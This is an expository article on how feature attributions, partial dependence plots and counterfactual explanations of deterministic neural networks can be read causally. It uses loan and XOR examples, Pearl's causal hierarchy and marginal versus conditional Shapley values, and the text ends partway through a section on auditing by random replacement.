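# Causal interpretation of post-hoc explanations of deterministic neural networks

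## Explanation methods, causal models and what an explanation can be about

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour, computed after training without changing the model. People want such explanations of neural networks because the networks are very hard to interpret directly. Each output depends on a very large number of interacting quantities, few of which mean anything to a lender or a patient. The networks discussed here are deterministic, so their weights are fixed and the same input always gives the same output. Explanations of them tend to use causal words. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the network rejected her application "because of" her income, or that her savings "raised" her score. How literally she can take those words depends first on what the explanation is about, and then on the method used to produce it.

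Suppose a bank trains a network on its past loans. The inputs are an applicant's annual income, savings and years in the current job. The output is an estimated probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%. One applicant, who earns £30,000 a year, is refused.

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is what in the input made the network's estimate so high. This question concerns the prediction, meaning the network's output, and it has an answer even if the network is very bad at predicting who will default. The second is how the applicant's real circumstances affect each other. If she moves to a better-paid job, her income rises, her savings probably rise too, and her years in the current job drop to zero. These relations hold among real-world features and would hold even if the bank had no network. The third is what would cause her to default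 or repay. This question concerns the outcome, the real quantity that the bank trained the network to predict.

A feature can lower the risk a model predicts without lowering the actual risk. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a rule-learning program that learned from records of pneumonia patients that those with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because the hospitals had a policy of sending them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Asthma did lower the program's predicted risk, but it did not protect people with pneumonia, and acting as if it did would have been dangerous.

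In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use one set of symbols for the true features of a person or object and another for the values entered into the program. The two normally match, but someone can change the income entered into the program without changing the person's actual income.

### The main explanation methods

Write f for the network, x = (x₁, …, x_d) for an input with d features, and f(x) for the prediction. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to f(x). The simplest score is the gradient,

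∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes as feature i moves slightly away from its present value. For an image classifier, the gradients of all the pixels make up a saliency map. A gradient covers only the immediate neighbourhood of x. If the loan network's estimate is flat between £25,000 and £35,000 and falls steeply above £40,000, income has a gradient of zero for our applicant, although a somewhat larger income would have brought an approval.

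Integrated gradients deal with this by comparing x with a reference input x′ and adding up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the predictions at the input and at the reference, and how they divide it among the features depends on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, works through the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Measured from (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Neither result is a mistake, although the function and the prediction are the same in both calculations.

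LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the network near x with something simpler. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by blanking out patches of an image, runs the network on each copy z, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few terms, by minimising

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here π(z) gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. The coefficients of g are the scores.

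The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. In an attribution the players are features. Let N be the set of all d features and v(S) the network's expected output when only the features in S are present. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

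The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in group S precede feature i when the features arrive in random order, and the second is what i adds to S. φᵢ is therefore the average of what i adds over all orders of arrival. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with absent features set to zero, whichever feature arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets ½. Exact calculation requires evaluating 2^d groups, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software such as the widely used SHAP package estimates the values from samples. A network also needs a value for every input, so v(S) requires a rule for filling in the dropped features, and researchers disagree about which rule is right.

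A partial dependence plot describes the network over a whole population. For a feature (or group of features) S and the remaining features C, the plot shows

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)].

An analyst sets income to £30,000 for everyone in the data, leaves their other features unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other incomes.

Counterfactual explanations leave scores aside and state how an input would have to differ for the model to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, introduce them with a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received an offer at £45,000. In symbols, one looks for the input x* that

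minimises distance(x, x*) subject to f(x*) = the desired output.

Several such inputs usually exist, and Wachter and colleagues think a few varied ones often help more than the single nearest one. Their definition holds every other variable constant and requires no knowledge of causal relations in the world. The £45,000 is therefore a value in the income field, with savings and years in the job unchanged.

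These methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Some of this disagreement must be estimation error, but the x₁x₂ example shows that the methods would disagree even without it. Their formulas make different comparisons, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which of these, if any, should be called causal.

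### Structural causal models and interventions

Most of this literature uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of cause, which does not depend on any explanation method. It is based on the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines this model as having four parts: background variables U, whose values are set outside the model; the variables V that the model accounts for; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. In the usual case, where no variable is an indirect cause of itself, the values of U determine the values of V, so all the chance in the model comes from the distribution over U.

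The functions look like regression equations but have a direction. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a student whose grade depends on her hours of study,

Grade = α + β · Hours + noise.

A teacher can reverse the equation to estimate study hours from grades, and the estimate may be quite good. But giving a student five extra points does not change how long she studied, so only the original equation remains valid when someone intervenes.

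An intervention, written do(X = x), formally defines interference. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this means deleting the arrows that point into X.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels according to the information that they need, and a small invented population of borrowers is enough to separate them. Half the borrowers have a steady job. Of those who do, 80% have savings; of those who do not, 20%. The chance of default depends on both:

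| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 5% | 10% |
| No steady job | 25% | 30% |

Assume that the table is causal, so that savings reduce the risk by five points in either group.

The level of seeing concerns what observing one thing implies about another. Among borrowers with savings, 80% have steady jobs, so the default rate for borrowers with savings is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. For those without savings, it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. An analyst with the bank's records would find a gap of 17 percentage points.

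At the level of doing, we ask what would happen if we took an action. If a charity gave savings to everyone, half the population would still have steady jobs, and the default rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. If everyone lost their savings, it would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, so the gap is now five points. With Y for default and X for savings, E[Y given X = x] is 9% with savings and 26% without, while E[Y given do(X = x)] is 15% with savings and 20% without. These values differ because finding that a person has savings is evidence that she has a steady job, but giving her savings is not.

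A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. Suppose a borrower with no steady job and no savings has defaulted. Would she have defaulted if she had had savings? To answer this, we need more than a table of default rates. We need the equation that determines default, including its background variable. Let this variable, U, represent her luck, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that people without steady jobs default when U is below 0.30 if they have no savings and below 0.25 if they do. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) describes the calculation in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. In this example, we infer from her default that U was below 0.30 (abduction), change the model so that she has savings (action), and calculate the probability that she still defaults (prediction). She still defaults if U was below 0.25, which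 has a probability of 0.25/0.30, or five in six.

In a different equation, savings could protect against the old misfortunes but expose people to new ones, such as a bad investment. Without savings, people would still default when U is below 0.30, but with savings they would default when U is above 0.75. The default rates would still be 30% and 25%, but this borrower would certainly have repaid. No experiment on savings could tell the two equations apart, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without savings at the same moment.

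Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the same scheme, explains that sales records alone cannot show what doubling a price would do, since customers may react to the new price in ways that past sales do not reflect. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, the kind of training the bank used, at the level of seeing. They add that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal answer. Nobody has the mechanisms behind loan defaults, but the bank has every weight of its network, so one can treat the network as a causal model in its own right.

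### Confounding and back-door adjustment

Savings and default have a common cause in the example, the steady job, and it accounts for the 12 extra points in the records. This is confounding. An analyst who has recorded the common cause Z can remove it without an experiment by using the back-door adjustment:

E[Y given do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y given X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

The 15% and 20% above came from this sum. As Janzing and colleagues point out, ordinary conditioning differs only in the weights. It uses P(Z = z given X = x) instead of P(Z = z), so savers count as 80% steadily employed rather than 50%, and the results are 9% and 26%.

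Adjusting for a set of variables Z is valid if Z meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that Z contain no effect of X and block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Adjusting for a common cause blocks the path through it, but adjusting for a common effect opens a path that was closed, so adding variables to Z can make an estimate worse. Unrecorded common causes can also bias the estimate, and analysts cannot detect this from the data.

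Zhao and Hastie noticed that the partial dependence plot has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, with the model's prediction in place of the expected outcome. If a network takes both savings and job status as inputs and learns the table of default rates perfectly, its partial dependence on savings is 15% and 20%, which is also the true effect of savings on default. If a network takes only savings as input, the best it can learn is 9% and 26%, so its plot shows a drop of 17 points. The plot describes this network correctly, because the output does fall by 17 points when someone changes the savings entry, but it overstates the effect of savings on borrowers' default rates by a factor of more than three.

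Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, makes the same distinction between "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world". He observes that hidden common causes can be a problem only when explaining the real world, since the machine's output depends only on its inputs.

Using a model to explain the real world requires assumptions from outside the model. Zhao and Hastie used partial dependence plots to examine how house prices vary with air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. To interpret the plots causally, they had to assume that pollution caused none of the other recorded features and that those features blocked every back-door path. The plots suggested that prices hardly responded to pollution until it passed a certain level and then dropped. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or due to remaining confounding.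 If the plotted feature does affect other features, the plot misses any influence that passes through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show a feature's direct effect on the model's output, meaning its effect when the other features are held fixed.

### Views on what an explanation reveals

Janzing and colleagues read an attribution as a measure of how the prediction changes when someone sets the network's inputs, regardless of how the real features are related. Other researchers want explanations to follow those relations, so that a rise in income also changes savings; the "total dependence plots" in *Causal Dependence Plots* are designed for this. Sarpong and Commey class most attributions as associational, and causal only under assumptions about the source of the data that few users state. Researchers also disagree about whether a counterfactual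 explanation such as "£45,000 would have been enough" names a cause of the refusal or only a nearby input with a different output. Some look for the actual cause of a single prediction, as a court does for a single injury. Others study the network's internals, treat an explanation as a simplified causal model of them, and test it by intervening on the parts. Several of these views are compatible because they concern different things. The conflicts are over which interventions are legitimate, for example whether to run the network on combinations of features that no applicant could have, and over how well explanations predict what a network will do under intervention.

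## How a deterministic network becomes a causal model

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, passes numbers in one direction through a series of layers. Each unit takes the values a₁, …, a_k of units in the layer before it and computes

h = σ(w₁a₁ + … + w_k·a_k + b).

Training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. The function σ is usually simple, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. We obtain a structural causal model by making each unit a variable, using the unit's formula as its equation, and drawing an arrow to it from every unit in the formula. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also treats the network's wiring as the causal diagram, the inputs as the background variables, and the weights and constants as what determines the equations.

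*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that running the network on a given input, under a given intervention, produces a list of values rather than a probability distribution. Probabilities appear only when an analyst draws the inputs or the interventions at random, for example by sampling from the bank's past applicants. Two analysts who sample from different groups of applicants may report different averages, but they will agree on what the network does with any particular applicant.

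Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state the construction as a proposition. A feedforward network with layers l₁, …, l_n has a corresponding structural causal model

M([l₁, …, l_n], U, [f₁, …, f_n], P_U),

where fᵢ contains the equations for the units in layer i, and U contains the random variables behind the inputs, with distribution P_U. The proof takes a few lines. Every layer after the first is a function of the previous one, and each input can be treated as a function of its own noise variable. Elsewhere in the paper they let several inputs share a hidden cause, since neighbouring pixels in an image vary together although neither changes the other.

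Their corollary removes the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. It replaces each hidden unit in the output's equation with that unit's own formula, and continues back through the layers until only inputs remain. This leaves the smaller model M′([l₁, l_n], U, f′, P_U), whose arrows run straight from inputs to outputs. The smaller model gives the same output as the full model for every input, but has no hidden units to intervene on.

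Neither model describes the world outside the network. In the bank's case, the diagram has no variable for actual default and no arrow from income to savings.

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries hidden values forward. Its compact diagram contains a loop, and a model with loops may have no solution. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) gives the example A = B + 1 and B = A + 1, which no pair of real numbers satisfies. The usual remedy is to give each unit a separate copy for every time step, so that all arrows point forward in time. The proposition of Chattopadhyay and colleagues holds for this unfolded network.

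If a network's output at one step becomes its input at the next, one input affects another through the network itself. Chattopadhyay and colleagues dealt with this complication in a network that was trained on flight data published by NASA and took its own predictions as its next inputs. To find the effect of changing one reading, they had to simulate the rest of the flight from the changed value rather than leave the later inputs as recorded.

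### A small network and its rivals

A network with two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its equations are

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

H₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Y = H₁ − 2·H₂.

It computes the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | H₁ | H₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
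| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, H₂ equals ReLU(H₁ − 1). This would be true for any other inputs too, since both expressions equal x₁ + x₂ − 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 and are zero otherwise. Someone who had recorded the units over millions of runs might therefore propose a rival model in which H₁ causes H₂. This model keeps the equations for H₁ and Y but uses H₂ = ReLU(H₁ − 1), and it fits every observation perfectly.

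We can distinguish the two models by running each on the input (1, 1) and setting H₁ to 0. In the real network, H₂ depends only on the inputs, so it stays at 1 and Y = 0 − 2·1 = −2. In the rival, H₂ falls to ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so Y = 0. This intervention puts the real network into a state that no input produces, since inputs make H₂ equal 1 only when H₁ is 2. Any experiment that distinguishes the models must also create a state that no input produces, because the models agree on every state that an input can produce. Researchers dispute whether such experiments are legitimate.

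The same experiment does not exclude every alternative. Suppose instead that H₂ causes H₁, through H₁ = H₂ + min(1, x₁ + x₂), and that the other two equations are those of the real network. This model also reproduces the whole table of runs, and do(H₁ = 0) gives −2 in it, just as in the real network. To exclude it, one has to set H₂. The values of Y at the input (1, 1) are:

| Intervention | Real network | Rival: H₁ causes H₂ | Rival: H₂ causes H₁ |
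|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(H₁ = 0) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| do(H₂ = 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Experiments on the inputs would not distinguish the three models, because substituting out the hidden units turns them all into the same function, Y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A Shapley value or a counterfactual explanation that uses only the network's outputs for different inputs would be identical for all three, so it cannot support any claim about which hidden unit affects which.

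When there are only six arrows to check, anyone who has the weights can read off the right diagram. In a large network, researchers usually want to describe groups of units or stages of processing that don't appear in the code, and they often infer these from records of the units' activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that they should treat such explanations as statistical estimates, which can be wrong or underdetermined by the data. In its example network, two internal units, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate explanation keeps some units and sets the rest to zero. Keeping A alone, B alone or both reproduces the output on every input.

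Interventions can settle such ties. In this example, with the input at 0, setting A to 1 makes the real output 1, whereas the explanation that keeps only B implies 0. The matching experiment on B excludes the explanation that keeps only A, which leaves the one with both units. Choosing the simplest explanation would instead rule out the one with both units and leave a tie between A alone and B alone, which no preference that treats the two units alike can break. In the XOR network, the same rule would favor the rival in which H₁ causes H₂, which has five arrows, over the real network, which has six. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that in larger networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

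### Exact counterfactuals for single cases

The counterfactual answer for the borrower who defaulted without savings was only a probability, because her default did not fully reveal her luck. In a deterministic network, the input gives the values of all the background variables, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) calls a "context", so there is nothing left to infer in the abduction step. To find what Y would have been at (1, 1) if H₁ had been 0, we replace the equation for H₁ with H₁ = 0 and run the network again, which gives exactly −2.

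An experimenter can run the same input twice, once with the intervention and once without it, which nobody can do with a borrower. The difference between the two runs is the individual causal effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write it as

y_{xᵢ=α}(u) − y(u),

where u is the input under study and α the value that the experimenter gives to input i. At (1, 1), setting x₁ to 0 raises Y from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. At (1, 0), the same intervention lowers Y from 1 to 0, and the effect is −1. Their own attributions average over many inputs, and here the two effects would cancel if both inputs were equally common.

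This precision requires knowing the input. Someone who knows only that Y was 1 cannot say what it would have been with x₁ set to 0. If the input was (0, 1), Y would still have been 1, and if it was (1, 0), Y would have been 0. This precision also applies only to the prediction, not to whether an applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Why observation becomes less informative

Determinism makes it harder to do the opposite task, inferring the diagram from data. Causal discovery programs rely on tests of independence. If two variables are independent, or become independent once the values of some others are known, the program leaves out the arrow between them. This step depends on an assumption called faithfulness, that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the diagram. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) explains that the part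 of the assumption used to find arrows can fail when variables combine as in an exclusive or, when influences along different paths cancel, or when one variable is a deterministic function of others.

The XOR network combines an exclusive or with deterministic relations. Suppose its two inputs are fair coin tosses. Then Y is independent of x₁, because Y is 1 half the time whichever value x₁ has, and the same is true of x₂. H₁ determines H₂, so a test will find H₂ and Y independent given H₁, even though H₂ is in the equation for Y with a weight of −2. The two inputs together determine H₁, so H₁ and Y are independent given x₁ and x₂. For every other variable in the network, some test therefore suggests that it has no arrow to Y.

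The same problem can arise without an exclusive or. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, where B is an exact function of A. A and C are independent given B, because A affects C only through B. But B and C are also independent given A, because A determines B. The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, removes the arrow between two variables whenever it finds such an independence between them, so its output shows no cause for C.

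Statisticians have tried to repair the rules. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) treats a deterministic variable as observed once all its direct causes are observed, and applies this rule repeatedly down the diagram. The diagram of the XOR network then correctly predicts that H₁ and Y are independent given both inputs. It does not predict that H₂ and Y are independent given H₁, because that independence results from the particular weights, and the diagram shows only which units are connected. *Factored space models* (2024) makes the more general point that when relations are deterministic, usually no diagram's connections match the independences exactly.

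Another repair, one of several listed in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025), removes deterministic variables from some diagrams without losing information. That may suit a medical study in which one recorded quantity is calculated from two others. But every hidden unit in a neural network is deterministic, so removing them all would leave only the reduced model from the corollary, without the internal workings that someone wanted to explain. Researchers who study those workings therefore rely much more than an epidemiologist would on interventions, which are easy to carry out on a network.

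### Whether a function can be a cause

One might object that none of this is causation. A function is a set of input-output pairs, and the number 2 does not cause its square to be 4. On this view, calling H₁ a cause of Y confuses a formula with a process. Philosophers have long disagreed about a closely related question, whether computational explanations of behaviour are causal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, think they are, and cite work by Piccinini and by Rusanen and Lappi that denies it.

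The objection is right about the function that the network computes. Exclusive or has no internal parts. A table with one row for each of the four inputs computes it just as well as the network does, and the table has no H₁ that could be set to 0. Geiger and colleagues accept something similar. They do not count recursive functions as computational models in the relevant sense, because recursive functions mathematically characterise everything that can be computed without describing a process that computes it.

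They argue that a model that does describe such a process becomes causal once someone has divided it into variables and defined what it means to intervene on them. Their example is a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One can treat each cell of the tape as a variable and intervene by holding a cell at a chosen symbol and blocking any attempt to rewrite it. Programmers already reason this way when they look for the line of code that caused a crash.

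This rests on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation. On that account, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, so that one can say what would have happened if those factors had been different and, at least in principle, control it. The claim that H₁ affects Y meets this standard because a programmer can stop the network after the first layer, overwrite one number and let it continue.

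An opponent could reply that the result, −2, still follows from the altered equations by arithmetic. That is true, but a planet's predicted position also follows from the equations of motion by arithmetic, and this does not make gravity a part of arithmetic. Whether a particular computer behaves as the equations require is a separate question, since a software bug could make it behave differently. Geiger and colleagues allow for this distinction by treating implementation as a relation between two causal models, so anyone who claims that a brain or a chip implements a computation must first describe that object as a causal model. The objection therefore seems to fail for a network running on a computer, but it remains a good reason not to draw conclusions about a network's internal causes from the function it computes.

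Miao responds to the objection more directly, by defining causation as a function from causes to effects, without mentioning interventions. Miao traces the idea to a brief mention by Bertrand Russell in 1912 and an explicit statement by Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher in 1966. Functions alone can express both that a light switch determines whether the light is on and that it does not affect the television. Causation has a direction because a function may give the same output for different inputs, and then the effect does not determine the cause. If this theory is correct, a network is causal simply because it consists of functions.

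The XOR network is a difficult case for the theory. Miao's basic definition is that one variable influences another if its value determines the other's in every possible world, meaning every complete set of values that satisfies the equations. Miao recognises that different models can have exactly the same possible worlds, as do the real network and its rivals. In all of those worlds H₁ determines H₂, but H₂ does not determine H₁, since H₂ is 0 both when H₁ is 0 and when H₁ is 1. The basic definition therefore implies that H₁ influences H₂, yet setting H₁ to another value in the real network never changes H₂.

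A defender can point out that Miao's full models also include arrows, and that the real network has no arrow from H₁ to H₂. But the functional relations hold equally in the rival models, so something other than these relations must make the real network's arrows the right ones, and interventionists can explain what it is.

### What remains a matter of choice

This answer requires interventionists to choose the variables, and a network does not come with a single correct set. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any black box has a trivial causal model with one hidden variable, the box's entire output as a function of its input. At the other extreme, one could treat every weight as a variable and ask what the network would have done after different training, although a post-hoc explanation takes the weights as fixed. Treating individual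 units as variables lies between these extremes, but a causal diagram of them may not be very informative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* notes that intervening on single units reveals a causal link from each unit to all the units downstream, so the diagram just copies the wiring.

A variable can also combine several units. In the XOR network, let S = H₁ − H₂ and T = H₂. S is 1 if at least one input is 1, and T is 1 only if both are, so S represents "or" and T represents "and". The output becomes Y = S − T. No information is lost, since H₁ = S + T and H₂ = T.

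Suppose someone asks what Y would have been at (1, 1) if the "and" part had been 0. In the original variables, setting H₂ to 0 and leaving H₁ at 2 gives Y = 2. In the new variables, setting T to 0 and leaving S at 1 gives Y = 1. The results differ because setting T changes both units, lowering H₁ from 2 to 1 along with H₂. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of variables like this a translation. They show that the two descriptions always agree if the interventions are matched correctly, although a simple intervention in one may require giving a unit a new formula in the other, instead of a fixed value. Both answers are therefore correct, and the question was ambiguous about whether to hold H₁ or S fixed.

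This freedom needs some limit. Geiger and colleagues interpret a result proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) to mean that, if translations are unrestricted and fairly weak conditions hold, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. The result matters most for causal abstraction, which explains a network by giving a simplified causal model of it.

The type of intervention is also a choice. Asiaee lists three types that are common in research on networks: setting a unit to zero, replacing the calculation of a group of units with another formula, and copying in a value from a run on a different input. Geiger and colleagues allow any operation that turns one model into another, but they require the chosen set of operations to behave like ordinary settings of variables. For example, the order of two interventions on different variables must not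 matter.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* runs its counterfactual experiments by changing the input and leaving the network as it is, instead of overwriting units, so every resulting state is one that some input can produce. In the XOR network, getting H₁ to 0 this way requires changing the input from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the output is 0. Overwriting H₁ gave −2. Both are answers to the question "what if H₁ had been 0?", but only the −2 shows the effect of H₁ with the inputs held fixed.

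## The view that attributions measure the effect of setting the network's inputs

The easiest way to intervene on a network is to change a number in its input. For example, a bank employee can change the income field, rerun the network and see how its estimate changes. Some researchers interpret feature attributions as measures of the effects of such changes. On this view, an attribution is a causal claim only about the network's prediction.

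### Separating the features from the inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue for this reading by distinguishing an applicant's real features, written here as X̃₁, …, X̃_d, from the inputs X₁, …, X_d that the program receives. Normally each input takes the value of its feature, Xⱼ = X̃ⱼ, and the network then computes Y = f(X₁, …, X_d). In the causal graph, arrows run from the features to the inputs and from the inputs to the output, but not between inputs.

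Suppose an analyst sets the inputs in a group S to one applicant's values, x_S. This replaces the copying equations for S and leaves those for the remaining inputs, C, as they were. Retyping a field changes nobody's real features, so the inputs in C keep the distribution that they have in the population. Therefore

E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_C)].

The right-hand side, the marginal expectation, is also the formula for partial dependence, so the analyst can estimate it the same way. Each run takes all the fields in C from a single past applicant, which preserves any dependence among them. If S contains only income, for example, savings and years in the job still vary together as they do in the population, but neither varies with income.

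The formula is the same whether income raises savings, savings raise income, or a third factor raises both. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output.

Shapley values have this causal reading if v(S) is the marginal expectation. Each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) then compares an intervention that sets the inputs in S with one that also sets input i. The marginal Shapley value of input i averages these differences.

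Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, instead defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, which draws the dropped features from their distribution given the values of the kept ones. Because this is hard to compute, their software approximated it with the marginal expectation, assuming that the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, because they think v(S) should have been defined as the marginal expectation in the first place. SHAP's developers have since changed its program for tree-based models to use the marginal expectation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which proposes a third definition based on the causal relations among real features, credits the "interventional" version of that program to Janzing and colleagues' argument.

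### A feature that the network ignores

A very small example brings out the difference. Janzing and colleagues take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. At the input (1, 1), the values of v are:

| Inputs kept | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
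| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is kept. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we know that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output is 1. If we type a 1 into the second field, the first field is still 0 for half the population, so the expected output is ½. The Shapley value of x₂ averages what it adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

conditional: ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ¼

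marginal: ½ · (½ − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.

The first input scores ¼ under the conditional definition and ½ under the marginal one, while the second scores ¼ and 0. Under both definitions, the two scores correctly add up to ½, the difference between this output and the average output.

Changing x₂ never changes the output of this function, so the score of ¼ is wrong if it is meant as a causal claim. Shapley values assign zero to a player who contributes nothing, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this property holds for v rather than for f. Under the conditional definition, v depends on whether x₂ is present, even though f does not depend on x₂.

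One could still defend the ¼ as a description of what an observer can infer, since a person who knows only the second feature can predict the output perfectly, and for some purposes that is worth knowing. But the conditional scores cannot show which feature the program uses. The function g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ gives the same outputs as f on all the inputs that occur, so both functions have conditional scores of ¼ and ¼. Their marginal scores differ, with ½ and 0 for f, and 0 and ½ for g. Computing the marginal scores requires running the functions on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in this population, and some researchers object to that.

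Most features are less closely related than these. Recall the borrowers whose default rate depends on whether they have savings and a steady job, and suppose that a network has learned those rates exactly. For a borrower with both, the network's estimate is 5%, against an average of 17.5%. The scores divide this difference of −12.5 percentage points as follows:

| | Savings | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
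| Conditional Shapley value | −4.75 | −7.75 |
| Marginal Shapley value | −2.5 | −10 |

Changing the savings entry from "no" to "yes" always lowers this network's estimate by five points. Half the population already has savings, so setting the entry to "yes" for everyone lowers the average estimate by 2.5 points, which is the marginal score. The conditional score is almost twice as large because people with savings are also more likely to have a steady job, so the score for savings includes part of the job's effect.

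The marginal score depends on the population as well as on the network. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example in which f = x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are independent, each equal to 1 or 2, with probabilities p and q of being 2. At the input (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, then x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.9, although the function adds its inputs with equal weight. Some critics have called this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value does more to explain why this output is unusual. On the causal reading, the scores compare setting an input to 2 with leaving it as it is in the population, where x₁ is already 2 for most people.

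Janzing and colleagues also tested the two definitions on linear models,

f(x) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_d·x_d,

for which they took the true contribution of feature j to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). In the first experiment they generated three correlated features from a Gaussian distribution, gave one of them a coefficient of zero and chose the other coefficients at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. A second version had ten features, three of them with zero coefficients. The last experiment used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. The marginal values came closer to the assumed true contributions, and were especially accurate for the features with zero coefficients. The results appear as histograms, without a figure for the typical error.

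These experiments measure how far conditional values depart from marginal ones when features are correlated, but they cannot show which definition is right. In a linear model, adding feature j to any group changes the marginal expectation by exactly αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). The experiments' ground truth is therefore the marginal Shapley value, and the marginal method could be wrong only through sampling error. The case for the marginal definition rests on the argument about interventions.

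### Auditing decisions by random replacement

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that all their ideas were already present, at least implicitly, in Datta, Sen and Zick's 2016 paper *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. That paper starts with the example of a moving company that uses a program to choose whom to hire. The program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. In the United States, a company accused of discrimination might be able to defend selecting for strength as a business necessity, so it is important to know which input the program uses.

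Datta and colleagues proposed testing which inputs a program uses by replacing them with random values. Suppose the program approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender entry with a random draw from all applicants, and the number of approvals stays the same. The analyst then restores gender and does the same with lifting ability. The number of women approved goes up by 20%, so the program was using lifting ability and not gender.

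To make this general, Datta and colleagues choose a quantity of interest Q, such as the approval rate for women or the decision about one person. They define the influence of input i as

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with input i replaced by an independent random draw).

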